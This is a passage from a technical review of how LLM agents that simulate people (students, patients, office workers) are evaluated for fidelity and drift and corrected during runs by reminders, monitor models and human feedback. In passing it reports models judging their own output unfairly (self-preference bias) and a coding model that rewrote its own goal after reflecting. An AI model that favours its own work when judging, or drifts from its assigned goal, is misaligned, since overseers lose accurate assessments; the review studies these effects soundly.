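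To apply them to a simulation, researchers describe each run with a list of numbers, such as how many experiments a student tried and when, and treat the list as a point in space. Each real run Xᵢ gets a neighbourhood, whose radius rᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour. With N real runs and M generated runs Yⱼ, the measures are

density = (1/kM) Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[Yⱼ is within rᵢ of Xᵢ]

coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[at least one Yⱼ is within rᵢ of Xᵢ]

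where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In a made-up example, four real office days have 20, 22, 24 and 40 activity switches, and four simulated days have 21, 21, 23 and 23. With k = 1, the neighbourhoods of the first three real days reach 2 switches in either direction, and that of the fourth reaches 16. Every simulated day falls into two neighbourhoods, so density is 8/4 = 2. Three of the four real days have a simulated day in their neighbourhood, so coverage is 0.75. The day with 40 switches has none, but one simulated day with 30 switches would cover it, because an isolated real day has a very wide neighbourhood.

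Naeem and colleagues prove that a perfect simulator has an expected density of exactly 1. A density of 2, as in the made-up case, suggests that the simulated days cluster around the most common kind of real day. A perfect simulator's expected coverage depends on k and, when the real and generated samples are large and equal in size, is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ. This gives 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.97 for k = 5, so a coverage of 0.5 is what a perfect simulator would be expected to score at k = 1 but a poor result at k = 5.

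Radmehr and colleagues use a newer, "clipped" version of both measures on their simulated students. They also use a judge model that has to identify a run's profile without seeing the label and check it for the profile's typical behaviours, while fixed rules look for mechanical repetition. They calibrated the whole test so that every real student passes. Two of their results, both from models without extra training, show why one number is not enough:

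| Simulated students | Density | Coverage | Pass the judge's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy simulation, GPT-OSS-120B, planning a stretch of behaviour at a time | 76% | 10% | 96% |
| Physics game, Qwen3-8B, choosing one action at a time | 48% | 69% | 7% |

Nearly all the simulated pharmacy students were convincing, but they represented only about a tenth of the real ones. The simulated physics students had a statistically better spread, but almost none passed the judge's test. Radmehr and colleagues conclude that these runs matched the overall statistics mechanically.

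They also report the result for the worst profile as well as the average. When GPT-OSS-120B chose one action at a time in the pharmacy simulation, average density was 22 percent, but it was zero for at least one profile.

These measures have a serious weakness with small samples. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) found that density was strongly biased and noisy with 10,000 examples or fewer, while coverage stayed at its maximum as the diversity of the generated data changed. Some of Radmehr and colleagues' profiles have only five students in the test set. For profiles with fewer than ten, they use one neighbour instead of three, because larger neighbourhoods would overlap so much that a few runs could cover every student. The clipped versions may behave better than the originals, but five students can hardly represent the full range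 of a profile.

Density and coverage computed over whole runs also don't separate initial misfit from drift. A run that starts well and ends badly could get the same score as one that is slightly off throughout. Radmehr and colleagues therefore also examined increasingly long opening portions of each run. With planning, GPT-OSS's simulated students fitted their profiles better as the run went on. Without planning, the fit stopped improving or declined towards chance.

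### How far people are from one another

Two groups of real people would not match perfectly, so zero is the wrong target for a simulation's distance from the human records. Researchers can find a realistic target by randomly splitting the people in the records into two halves, measuring the distance between the halves, and repeating this many times. The typical distance is the human-to-human floor. A simulation near this floor is about as close to the records as another sample of people would be.

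The floor can be high when samples are small. If the early shares in the office example came from 50 independent observations of people, a second sample of 50 from the same office would differ from the first by about 0.14 on average, just by chance. The agents' late distance of 0.15 would then be very weak evidence of a problem. With 5,000 observations in each sample, the floor would be about 0.014, and the same distance would be clear evidence. Researchers should put all of a person's records into the same half, because observations of one person tend to resemble one another and splitting them between halves would make the floor too low.

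Agreement between human samples also varies from one quantity to another within the same data. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split its human respondents in half 1,000 times and checked whether the two halves ranked the survey's questions in the same order. For average answers, the halves correlated at 0.98, well above the 0.71 correlation between a model's predictions and a half-sample. For the survey's ideology measure, the halves correlated at only 0.35, so we shouldn't expect a model to do very well on it.

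On ideology, one model's correlation was 0.47, higher than the 0.35 between the two human halves. This isn't evidence that the model is more human than people, because a half-sample contains random noise and a prediction doesn't, so a good prediction can be closer to one half than the other half is. The square root of 0.35, about 0.59, is a rough estimate of the correlation a noise-free prediction could achieve. When the measure is a distance, the equivalent precaution is to compare one half of the people with both the other half and an equally large sample of agents.

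### Comparing early and late windows

In the office example, the agents' distance from people rises from 0.05 in the early window to 0.15 in the late one. The early distance is the initial misfit, and the increase of 0.10 is drift measured against human records. Drift measured against the agents' own early behaviour is larger, at 0.20, but it includes some change that a faithful simulation should show, because people also talk more and use the computer less as the day goes on. The distance between people's early and late behaviour is 0.05.

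Other agents with the same opening could have ended the day differently:

| Agents' behaviour in the late window | Distance from their own opening | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Exactly as in the early window | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 points less computer, 5 points more conversation | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The perfectly stable agents end up further from people, at 0.10 instead of 0.05. The agents in the last row change exactly as much as people do, and their distance stays at 0.05. Subtracting the human change from the agents' own change is unreliable, because total variation measures the size of a change and not its direction. The subtraction happens to give the right answer in the first row (0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15), but it fails for the stable agents.

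Real people change over longer periods too. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, collected 6,086 texts by 412 researchers, bloggers and journalists who had each written for at least five consecutive years. For every text, three models each wrote one on the same topic and of the same length. Cao and colleagues then turned each year's writing into a list of numbers and added up the distances between consecutive years.

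For 75 to 85 percent of authors, depending on the model, the human texts changed more in meaning than the models' texts did. For emotional tone, style and signs of personality, the figure was 76 to 97 percent. Giving the models summaries of their earlier texts made little difference. However, the models' vocabulary changed more than people's, so a developer who measured only word choice would conclude that the models change too much. The models were all small or early ones, and they wrote single texts rather than playing a person in a simulation.

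### A simulated office and its real counterpart

Cheng and colleagues followed most of this procedure with real data. They recorded a four-room shared office with 11 cameras for 43 hours over one working week. They closely followed five of the 55 people who appeared on video, for about 29 hours each over roughly four days. Human annotators labelled what each person was doing, using six categories: computer, conversation, meal, break, phone and out of the room. In a test on 200 frames, all four annotators chose the same label 87 percent of the time.

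They then simulated these five people with three language models and gave the agents six different kinds of information:

- only a name and pronouns;
- a persona that the real person had written;
- a persona with habits inferred from the recordings;
- a persona and two real days as examples;
- a persona and statistical priors, which are probabilities calculated from that person's recordings;
- a hybrid of inferred habits and statistical priors.

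With statistical priors, the language model no longer chooses the agent's next activity. The program draws candidates from two sets of probabilities, one for what this person usually does after the current activity and one for what they usually do at this time of day. It also draws the length of each activity from the recordings. The language model still drafts a plan for the day and fills in the details of each action. In the hybrid, the candidates also include the language model's suggestions.

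| Information given to the agents | Time allocation (JS) | Next activity (JS) | Switches per day, compared with people | Variation between one person's days (JS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns | 0.21 | 0.36 | −13.0 | 0.058 |
| Persona, self-written | 0.24 | 0.35 | −10.8 | 0.043 |
| Persona, inferred habits | 0.19 | 0.31 | −15.0 | 0.064 |
| Persona and example days | 0.22 | 0.33 | −13.4 | 0.044 |
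| Statistical priors | 0.010 | 0.107 | +38.0 | 0.018 |
| Hybrid | 0.010 | 0.091 | +32.3 | 0.026 |
| Real people | – | – | 26.7 switches | 0.097 |

The personas made little difference. The one that people had written about themselves even gave slightly worse time allocation than a name alone.

Statistical priors brought the shares of time and the order of activities much closer to the recordings, but the simulated days were too fragmented, with about 65 switches between activities instead of 27. One likely reason is that each draw depends only on the current activity and the time of day, so the priors don't represent a worker who leaves a report to get coffee and then goes straight back to it. Cheng and colleagues list this lack of history as a limitation and suggest that priors based on longer sequences might produce more coherent days.

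The same design probably makes the simulated days too similar. A real person has some days full of meetings and some quiet ones, but the priors pool them all, so every simulated day is drawn from the same averaged pattern. Splitting a day into more, shorter episodes makes the days even more alike, because the random differences between episodes average out. All six kinds of agent varied less from day to day than real people did, and those with statistical priors varied least.

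The agents were furthest from people in the morning. For agents with only a name, the JS divergence in time allocation, measured in two-hour windows, was above 0.41 between 9 and 11 a.m., then fell to 0.37, 0.17 and finally 0.15 between 3 and 5 p.m. Agents with personas followed much the same pattern. By this measure, the agents showed no sign of drifting away from people over a single working day, and their poor initial fit was the bigger problem. However, mornings may be harder to simulate. Starting some runs at noon would help to show whether the poor fit comes from the start of the run or the time of day.

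A weakness of the main comparison is that Cheng and colleagues took the priors, example days and inferred habits from the same days they used for the test. They therefore ran a smaller experiment with one model, leaving out one recorded day at a time and comparing the simulation with the left-out day. As a human reference, they compared each person's left-out day with the average of that person's other days.

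| Compared with a day left out | Time allocation (JS) | Next activity (JS) | Gap in switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's other days | 0.065 | 0.26 | 5.8 |
| Statistical priors | 0.071 | 0.35 | 32.5 |
| Name only, or any of the three personas | 0.28–0.30 | 0.36–0.50 | 16.8–19.6 |

The agents with statistical priors matched the time allocation of the missing day almost as closely as the person's own other days did. This is a better test than the main comparison, where the score of 0.010 was so low partly because the program already had the answers. These agents mostly lost their advantage in choosing the next activity, but they still came closer than the others on sequences of three or four activities. The agents still switched activities too often. The test covers only new days of the same people, so it doesn't show how well the results would carry over to a colleague whom the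 cameras had never recorded.

Averaging over the five people made every simulation look better. For the two kinds of agent with statistical priors, the divergence in next activities on the missing days was 0.33 when Cheng and colleagues compared each agent with the person it simulated, and 0.20 when they compared the average agent with the average person. All these figures are rough because they come from five people in one office, but the measures disagreed in the same way for all three models in the main experiment.

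### What consistency scores measure

Many developers have no recordings of this kind and measure consistency instead. Abdulhai and colleagues define three measures that rely on a judge model. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge finds y consistent with x, and 0 otherwise. P is the persona, and r₁ to r_T are the agent's lines in a conversation.

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the persona:

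C = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that contradict none of the agent's earlier lines. Taking the minimum means that one contradiction is enough to fail a line:

C = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T and i < t

For Q&A consistency, the judge model writes K multiple-choice questions about the persona, each with a correct answer aₖ. The agent answers them at each point in the conversation, and âₜₖ is its answer to question k after line t:

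C = (1/TK) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

One of the project's sample conversations shows how the first measure works. The persona is Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery. The agent introduces itself as someone from the Pacific Northwest who works in search and rescue, then describes a cliff rescue. The judge marks both lines as inconsistent. In the next three lines, the agent talks about working at a non-profit it has invented. These lines pass because the judge sees each one without the rest of the conversation, and a love of nature fits the persona. The score is 3/5 = 0.6, even though the agent never returned to the persona's actual life.

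Before any retraining, Abdulhai and colleagues measured five models in three roles. Each cell gives prompt-to-line, line-to-line and Q&A consistency, in that order.

| Model | Student | Patient | Chat partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.51 / 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.90 / 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 / 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.96 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 / 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.99 / 0.75 |
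| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.46 / 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.64 / 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.85 |

The two larger models were very consistent when playing students and chat partners but not when playing patients, where fewer than half of Qwen3 32B's lines fitted the persona. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models have difficulty maintaining an unhappy persona.

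Line-to-line scores are mostly high, even where the persona has slipped. In longer conversations with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, prompt-to-line consistency gradually fell while line-to-line consistency rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that lines that depart from the persona agree with one another, as the search-and-rescue stories do. They therefore consider line-to-line consistency less reliable on its own and chose prompt-to-line consistency as the reward for retraining.

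The scores also depend on the judge, Llama 3.1 70B. To check the judge, the researchers had thirty people rate lines from the conversations for consistency on a six-point scale, then reduced the ratings to yes or no. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the paper's tables, the average kappa is 0.552 between the judge and people and 0.303 among the people. The paper's text gives 0.400 and 0.063. In both cases, the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with one another.

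Even the tables need some caution, because they list 49.6 percent raw agreement but a kappa of 0.504 for Q&A consistency in open-ended chat. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it cannot be higher than raw agreement if both come from the same ratings.

Some of the judge's individual decisions are also doubtful. In another sample conversation, the patient has severe imposter syndrome and puts every success down to luck. The judge rejected a line in which he fears that one wrong move will bring everything crashing down, reasoning that such a patient would not fear failure. Many therapists would probably disagree. People also agreed little with one another (kappa was 0.259 for the patient role), which suggests that it is often unclear what counts as consistent.

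Real patients contradict themselves, and some of what they say would not fit a short description of their condition. If researchers ran the same judge on transcripts of real therapy sessions, with a persona written from each patient's notes, they would know what score a faithful simulation should get. That score would almost certainly be below 1, and an agent that scored higher would be more consistent than the people it simulates.

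## Correcting agents while the simulation runs: self-critique, monitors and reminders

A program can correct an agent during a run by changing its next prompt. The program can add a sentence, repeat the persona or present the conversation differently. Because the model stays the same, the program has to keep making the correction until the run ends.

### Who judges, when, and what goes into the prompt

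Having the agent judge itself takes the least compute. *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives an example of a prompt that makes the model ask and answer five questions about its character and the conversation so far before replying. The prompt is used there to produce training data, but it would work just as well in a live simulation. A separate monitor, which may run on the same model as the agent or a different one, requires extra model calls, but the developer can control exactly what input it gets.

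The program can intervene on a fixed schedule, which requires no judge, or when a score moves too far from a reference value. Using a threshold should avoid unnecessary corrections, but it requires constant scoring, and the program can react only after the behaviour has changed.

A program that reminds an agent of its persona can also update that persona. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a system of digital twins, keeps a "memory anchor" with each person's identity, speaking style, values and recent commitments. It periodically refreshes the anchor and adds beliefs the agent has newly expressed. This lets an agent change its mind, as people do. But if the agent says something its real counterpart never would, the next refresh could make the mistake a permanent part of the persona.

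### Reminders and targeted instructions in 1,200 conversations

Leins and colleagues compared most of these options in their 28-message conversations between a simulated student with ADHD and a friend. In each conversation, one of four models played the student: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 35B. DeepSeek always played the friend, who asks open questions and never brings up its own stories. The student persona had either high or moderate symptoms. They tested six conditions and ran each combination of model, persona and condition 25 times, for a total of 1,200 conversations.

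After every four messages, all four models rated the student on 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. They saw only those four messages, not the persona. The student's score at that checkpoint was the average of the models' totals.

One condition had no correction. The other five worked as follows:

- **Reminder, on schedule or by threshold.** Two fixed sentences tell the agent to remember the persona in its system prompt and to carry on in a way that reflects it.
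- **Full persona, on schedule or by threshold.** The program inserts the complete persona text again.
- **Specific instruction, by threshold only.** DeepSeek, as the monitor, receives the persona, the last four messages, and a table that compares each symptom's current rating with its rating in the first four messages. It then writes two to four sentences about which behaviours the student should show more or less of in the current situation.

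The scheduled version corrected the agent after messages 8, 16 and 24. The threshold version corrected it at any checkpoint from message 8 to message 24 where the total score was at least 4.3 points (4.4 for the moderate persona) away from its value after the first four messages. Leins and colleagues chose these thresholds because uncorrected conversations typically differed by that much in their opening scores. The agent saw each correction for only one reply.

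| Correction | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder | schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder | threshold | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | threshold | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | threshold | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every correction slowed the decline without stopping it. The percentages in the last column cover only the conversation after message 8, when corrections could start to have an effect. From then on, uncorrected students lost about 2.4 points per checkpoint, while students with specific instructions lost 0.3. The relative difference is smaller over the whole conversation, where the average score fell by 19.9 points without correction and by 7.7 with specific instructions, which is 61 percent less.

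The fitted rates imply that about 6 of those 7.7 points were already lost by message 8. Making the first correction earlier might therefore help more than wording it better, but none of the conditions tested an earlier correction.

Timing made no consistent difference, but this is a weak test of thresholds in general because the students drifted so quickly that they were nearly always over the limit. When the threshold version used reminders, the median conversation triggered all five possible corrections, compared with three on the fixed schedule. The threshold versions scored higher at messages 16 and 24, but those are the only two checkpoints after message 8 where students on the schedule had gone eight messages without a correction.

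The effect of the fixed prompts also wore off fast. The scores of students on the schedule rose by an average of 0.8 points between checkpoints when they received the full persona in that interval, and fell by 5.2 when they didn't. In the reminder group, scores fell by 0.6 points in intervals with a reminder and 4.8 in those without. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the intervals without a prompt include the steep fall at the start. The last checkpoint came straight after a scheduled correction, so these groups' final scores are probably inflated too.

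In separate runs, Leins and colleagues scheduled five corrections instead of three. The final score rose only from 10.9 to 12.2 with reminders and from 13.2 to 13.6 with the full persona. This suggests that the specific instructions worked better because of their content, not how often the agent received them. They were the least frequent of the threshold corrections, with a median of three per conversation, but this is partly because they worked, since a student who stays near the opening score triggers fewer corrections.

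Repeating the full persona seems somewhat better than a reminder. The advantage was 0.28 points per checkpoint across all conversations, but not statistically clear for either version of the persona separately. For the student with moderate symptoms, neither kind of reminder was detectably better than no correction. Leins and colleagues recommend repeating the full persona on a schedule as a simple baseline because it needs no monitor.

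### The target was the conversation's own opening

None of these scores involves a real student. A correction counted as successful if the later messages showed as many symptoms as the first four. Nobody knows how the number of symptoms would change over 28 messages between a real teenager with ADHD and a friend. It might well fall, because people who have complained about losing their homework usually move on to another subject.

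The opening may even be the least realistic part of the conversation. The persona prompt lists about a dozen symptoms and asks the agent to talk honestly about its experiences in a way that fits them, so a model might mention many of them in its first messages. If so, the uncorrected conversation could become more natural as the symptoms come up less often, while the best correction would preserve the exaggeration. Leins and colleagues write that "stability is not validity" and acknowledge that an inaccurate opening can become the target.

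The evidence that specific instructions work better has another weakness. The monitor received ratings for the same 18 symptoms that were later used to evaluate the student. If the restlessness rating drops, the monitor tells the student to fidget, the student mentions fidgeting, and the rating goes back up, whether or not the student is any more lifelike. A fairer test would use different questionnaires for correction and evaluation, or ask people who know such students to rate the conversations.

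The same models played the students and judged them. In a quarter of the conversations with specific instructions, DeepSeek was the student, the friend, the monitor and one of the four judges. The judges' average was very reliable (0.97 out of a maximum of 1), so the four models applied the questionnaire almost identically. But they could still all be wrong in the same way about how ADHD looks in conversation.

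### Diagnosing the cause of a failure

The difference between a general reminder and a specific instruction suggests that it helps to find out what has gone wrong. Li and Wu (2026) take this further in *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue*, which deals with fictional characters in a company's chat system. They point out that a character may forget an earlier quarrel because the program never stored the event, because it stored the event but failed to retrieve it, or because the model ignored a memory that was in the prompt. Reminding the model of the persona would not reliably fix any of these faults.

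In this method, a language model reads test conversations, cites the line that went wrong, and names the component that probably caused the failure. It then proposes a small change to the character's memory, its standing instructions, or the rules that assemble each prompt. The program tests the change on the scene that failed and on scenes where the old behaviour was right, and keeps the old version if the new one isn't better. The method then uses the record of successful and failed repairs to improve the rules for diagnosis. Lasting changes take effect between rounds of testing, so this is slower than a reminder during a conversation, but it also doesn't change the model's weights.

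Li and Wu tested 50 characters on five models, with two conversations of 100 rounds for each combination. The share of bad replies fell from 14.0 percent with the old version to 4.9 percent with the new one. In 600 blind comparisons, however, people preferred the new version only 294 times, or just under half. They preferred the old one 119 times and had no preference 187 times.

Li and Wu tested the method internally with AI-generated conversation partners and did not measure how much each part contributes. The errors they count include repetition, stalled plots and speaking for the user. Avoiding these errors improves the story, but it is little evidence that a simulated patient or voter acts like a real one.

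### Labelling the history from the agent's point of view

Some failures come from how the program presents the conversation, and changing the presentation can remove them without a judge. Developers train chat models on transcripts that label one speaker "user" and the other "assistant". These labels fit a conversation between a person and a model, but when two models talk to each other, each one generates its replies as the assistant, so a shared transcript with fixed labels gives at least one of them the wrong labels.

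In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) think this contributes to echoing, a failure in which an agent takes over its partner's role. For example, a client who came for advice may start giving it. Their framework stores each line under its speaker's name. Before an agent replies, the framework rebuilds the history for that agent, marking its own lines as "self" and the other's as "partner" without changing the words or their order.

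They measured drift with three questions about the persona, which ask what values guide the person's decisions, how the person copes with stress, and what motivates the person at this stage of life. The agent answered them before the conversation began and again at set points, in separate calls that left no trace in the conversation. A program then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

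Drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

Here A₀ is the answer at the start, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E converts an answer into a list of numbers. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so two answers with the same meaning should have a drift near 0.

Luo and Laban compared the two ways of presenting the history, using 50 personas with three conversations each. In each test, the client and its adviser ran on the same model.

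| Model | Values | Coping with stress | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.024 | −0.042 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.036 | −0.031 | −0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen-Plus | −0.032 | −0.032 | −0.008 |

The figures measure how much drift changes when the program relabels the history. Nearly all are modest improvements. The largest, for GPT-4o mini's answers about stress, is three quarters of a standard deviation.

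These probes rely on the agent's description of itself. The *Stable Personas* experiment found that this description can hold steady while the agent's behaviour changes, so the probes may miss a good deal of drift. They can also count reasonable change as drift. A client who has spent twenty messages talking through money worries might sincerely give a new answer about coping with stress.

The result for echoing is more convincing because it concerns what the agents did in the conversation. With the ordinary history, two trained annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations, depending on which two models were talking, and the rate was highest when GPT-4o mini talked to itself. With the relabelled history, they found none in any of the nine pairings. Readers can recognise that a client who starts counselling the counsellor is a mistake without comparing the conversation to human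 records. The method also adds no text to the prompt and requires no extra calls, so there is little reason not to use it. However, the models tested are fairly old, and newer ones may echo less even without it.

### Agents that may rewrite themselves

The core of the persona stays fixed in all the methods so far except the refreshed anchor of *AI YOU Town*. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents can revise it. Its 25 agents, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, live in a desert without enough water for everyone, and an agent that runs out dies. Each agent has a fixed original profile, which lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a current profile, which starts as a copy of the original.

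Agents write their own memories and score each one from 1 to 10 for importance. Once the scores of new memories add up to a threshold, the program gives the agent both profiles and its most important memories, and prompts it to decide whether its current profile should change. The prompt includes a note that most reflections change nothing.

In nine runs of up to 300 steps, with the threshold at 60, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 (24 percent), concerned self-deception. Seraveth, a disgraced negotiator, resolved, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Hale is a water trader whose original profile calls him "constitutionally allergic to charity". In one run he rewrote his profile five times without completing a trade, and finally described himself as "capable of self-deception".

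A profiteer dying of thirst probably wouldn't keep this sort of diary. Ng and colleagues suggest several explanations for such statements besides the agents' experiences. The model's training may favour such statements, the desert setting may prompt familiar moral language, and showing an agent two versions of itself may suggest that it should have changed. To separate these explanations, they would need runs without personas and runs where the agent doesn't see its original profile, but they have done neither.

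They also varied the threshold, in three separate runs of 40 steps:

| Threshold | Revisions | Average step of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 of 25 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 of 25 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 of 25 |

A low threshold gives agents more chances to reflect, so the mechanism nearly guarantees this pattern. The pattern still matters to developers because a technical setting partly determines how often simulated people change their principles.

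Ruthless characters gained two rules that protect others at each of the lower thresholds and none at the highest. This would fit a pull towards the well-behaved assistant, but eight revisions in total are too few to establish it. Raw counts of boundaries can also mislead. In one of the longer runs, the ruthless characters gained a net nine boundaries, but when Ng and colleagues sorted these by meaning, only one protected other people.

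The evidence comes from one model, the same 25 characters each time, and one run per threshold. The classification relied partly on one person's judgement. Many agents died before they could reflect, as Hale did in six of the nine longer runs. Ng and colleagues also did not establish that agents acted differently after rewriting the text of their profiles.

The experiment does point to a problem with self-evaluation. If a judge compares an agent's behaviour with its current profile, an agent that has rewritten its profile to match its behaviour will look consistent. Keeping the original profile makes the change visible, but only records of real people in similar situations could show whether the change is realistic.

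A coding example with a known right answer shows a model changing its own goal. *MAR* (2025) describes a model that had to write a function named "double_the_difference" to add up the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model reflected on its mistake, concluded that the function should double the difference between the numbers, and rewrote the whole function to do that, which left it further from the goal than the first attempt.

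### How models judge their own output

Even with a fixed target, a model may fail to notice its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct an error in their own answer with how often they correct the same error when it comes from somebody else. The blind spot for their own errors averaged 64.5 percent across fourteen open models, and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The models evidently have the knowledge they need to correct these errors. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" after the answer reduces the blind spot by 89.3 percent.

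These figures come from tests that don't involve role-play, and judging whether a remark is out of character is much harder than checking a sum. If the blind spot also occurs in role-play, an agent is more likely to catch a mistake when a prompt makes it stop and check for one than when it continues the conversation. Presenting the draft as somebody else's work may help for the same reason.

Models may also score their own output unfairly. This is difficult to measure, because a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models scored the answers. Each of the 20 then chose between its own answer and another model's that had scored within 0.25 points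 of it on a ten-point scale. It made every choice twice, with the order reversed the second time, and was counted as preferring its own answer only if it chose that answer both times.

The bias is the difference between two rates:

β = ρ − ρ₀

Here ρ is how often the model chose its own answer in these pairs, and ρ₀ is how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Subtracting ρ₀ removes the effect of general preferences, such as a preference for long answers.

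Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19 percent, against a baseline of 42 percent. *UDA* (2025) found that, on another set of questions, some models overrated their own answers by up to 90 percent and others underrated theirs by up to 38 percent.

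A model that judges itself may therefore be too lenient or too harsh, and a developer can't tell which without testing it. This bias matters most when an agent compares its own text with someone else's, such as when it decides whether to keep its draft or accept a monitor's rewrite. A lenient model would tend to keep the draft, and a harsh one would give up lines that were fine. When an agent chooses among its own drafts, the bias applies to all of them and should largely cancel out.

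*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models rate their own earlier output more favourably than identical output that the prompt attributes to another model. An agent that reviews its last reply within the same conversation is exposed to this bias.

### The case for a separate judge

A monitor on a different model avoids some of these problems, because models are better at correcting mistakes that aren't their own. The developer can also hide the author's name from the monitor, which seems wise because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that such labels distort judgments in both directions. Asking narrower questions helps as well. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers on five separate qualities and take the majority verdict, which reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average among strongly biased judges.

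*PersonaArena* (2026), a role-play test in which a panel of models debates its verdict, reports that the panel reduces the biases of individual judges but doesn't match careful human judgement. A panel can't correct an error that all its members share, such as expecting every customer to be polite.

Separate judges also make basic mistakes about dialogue. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify which character was speaking in passages from novels, scripts and videos. People were right 90.8 percent of the time, and the models did worse. A judge that makes this mistake is unlikely to know whether an agent is in character.

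False alarms are a particular concern in a correction loop because each one changes the behaviour of an agent that was doing fine. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 compared 327 answers from a simulated customer with the persona and marked 20 as conflicts. Human reviewers found that all 20 were false alarms. In some cases, the model had inferred a contradiction from details that the persona didn't mention.

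In Luo and Laban's data, this problem seems to grow as a simulation improves. When echoing was common, 97 percent of the conversations their judge flagged contained it. After the relabelling, the annotators found no echoing, but the judge still flagged 3 to 24 percent of conversations.

For example, suppose a judge catches 86 percent of bad replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. If half of 1,000 replies are bad, it flags 430 bad replies and 25 good ones, so nearly every correction is justified. If a correction loop has already reduced the bad replies to 20 of the 1,000, the same judge flags about 17 of them along with 49 good ones. About three out of four corrections now push an agent away from correct behaviour, and the judge's own scores don't show this. People have to read a sample of the flagged replies to detect the problem, and a sample of the others because the judge can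 also miss real failures.

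## Putting people in the correction loop

A model judge may share the misconceptions of the agents it judges, so one alternative is to ask people, whose choices differ from a model's. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, eight software engineers steered some of the agents in simulated social events. At each decision, GPT-4o wrote three candidates and ranked them by preference. The engineers chose the candidate GPT-4o ranked first for 40 percent of actions, 35 percent of lines of dialogue and 31 percent of plans, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance.

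### What people can supply

| Feedback | Example for a simulated patient | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 out of 7 for realism | comparing versions, rewarding a model in training | doesn't identify the fault |
| Rewritten action | the patient doubts a compliment instead of accepting it | repairing one step, giving a model an example to copy | slow to write, covers one situation |
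| General rule | "Be hesitant when someone encourages you" | changing many later replies without retraining | the agent may apply it too often |
| List of telltale artefacts | long messages, tidy accounts of one's own feelings | searching many transcripts, often automatically | covers only faults that somebody has noticed |
| Demonstration | a person plays the patient for a whole session | showing how behaviour unfolds over many turns | may be acting rather than real behaviour |

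Choosing between candidates is quicker than rewriting. Judging by the size of their data set, the engineers made about 28,000 decisions in four weeks, or roughly 175 per person per working day. They wrote their own version in only 4 percent of cases, but in 12 percent of dialogue cases.

Some general platforms can also take human feedback, including Wang, Gao and colleagues' *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) and GenSim. However, Tang and colleagues tested GenSim's corrections only with GPT-4o standing in for the human.

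### Who gives the feedback

Domain experts, such as counsellors and teachers, have met many people like those the agents represent, so they have some sense of what is typical and what varies. But their experience is selective, because a counsellor meets only people who seek help and hears only what they are willing to say.

People from the simulated population know things they may hide from professionals, such as why a pupil pretends to understand. But each mainly knows their own life, and people describe their own habits imperfectly. In Cheng and colleagues' office study, agents given personas that the workers had written about themselves were no more faithful than agents given only a name. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, lists students among the possible human evaluators, but the projects described below relied on professionals, trainees or hired annotators.

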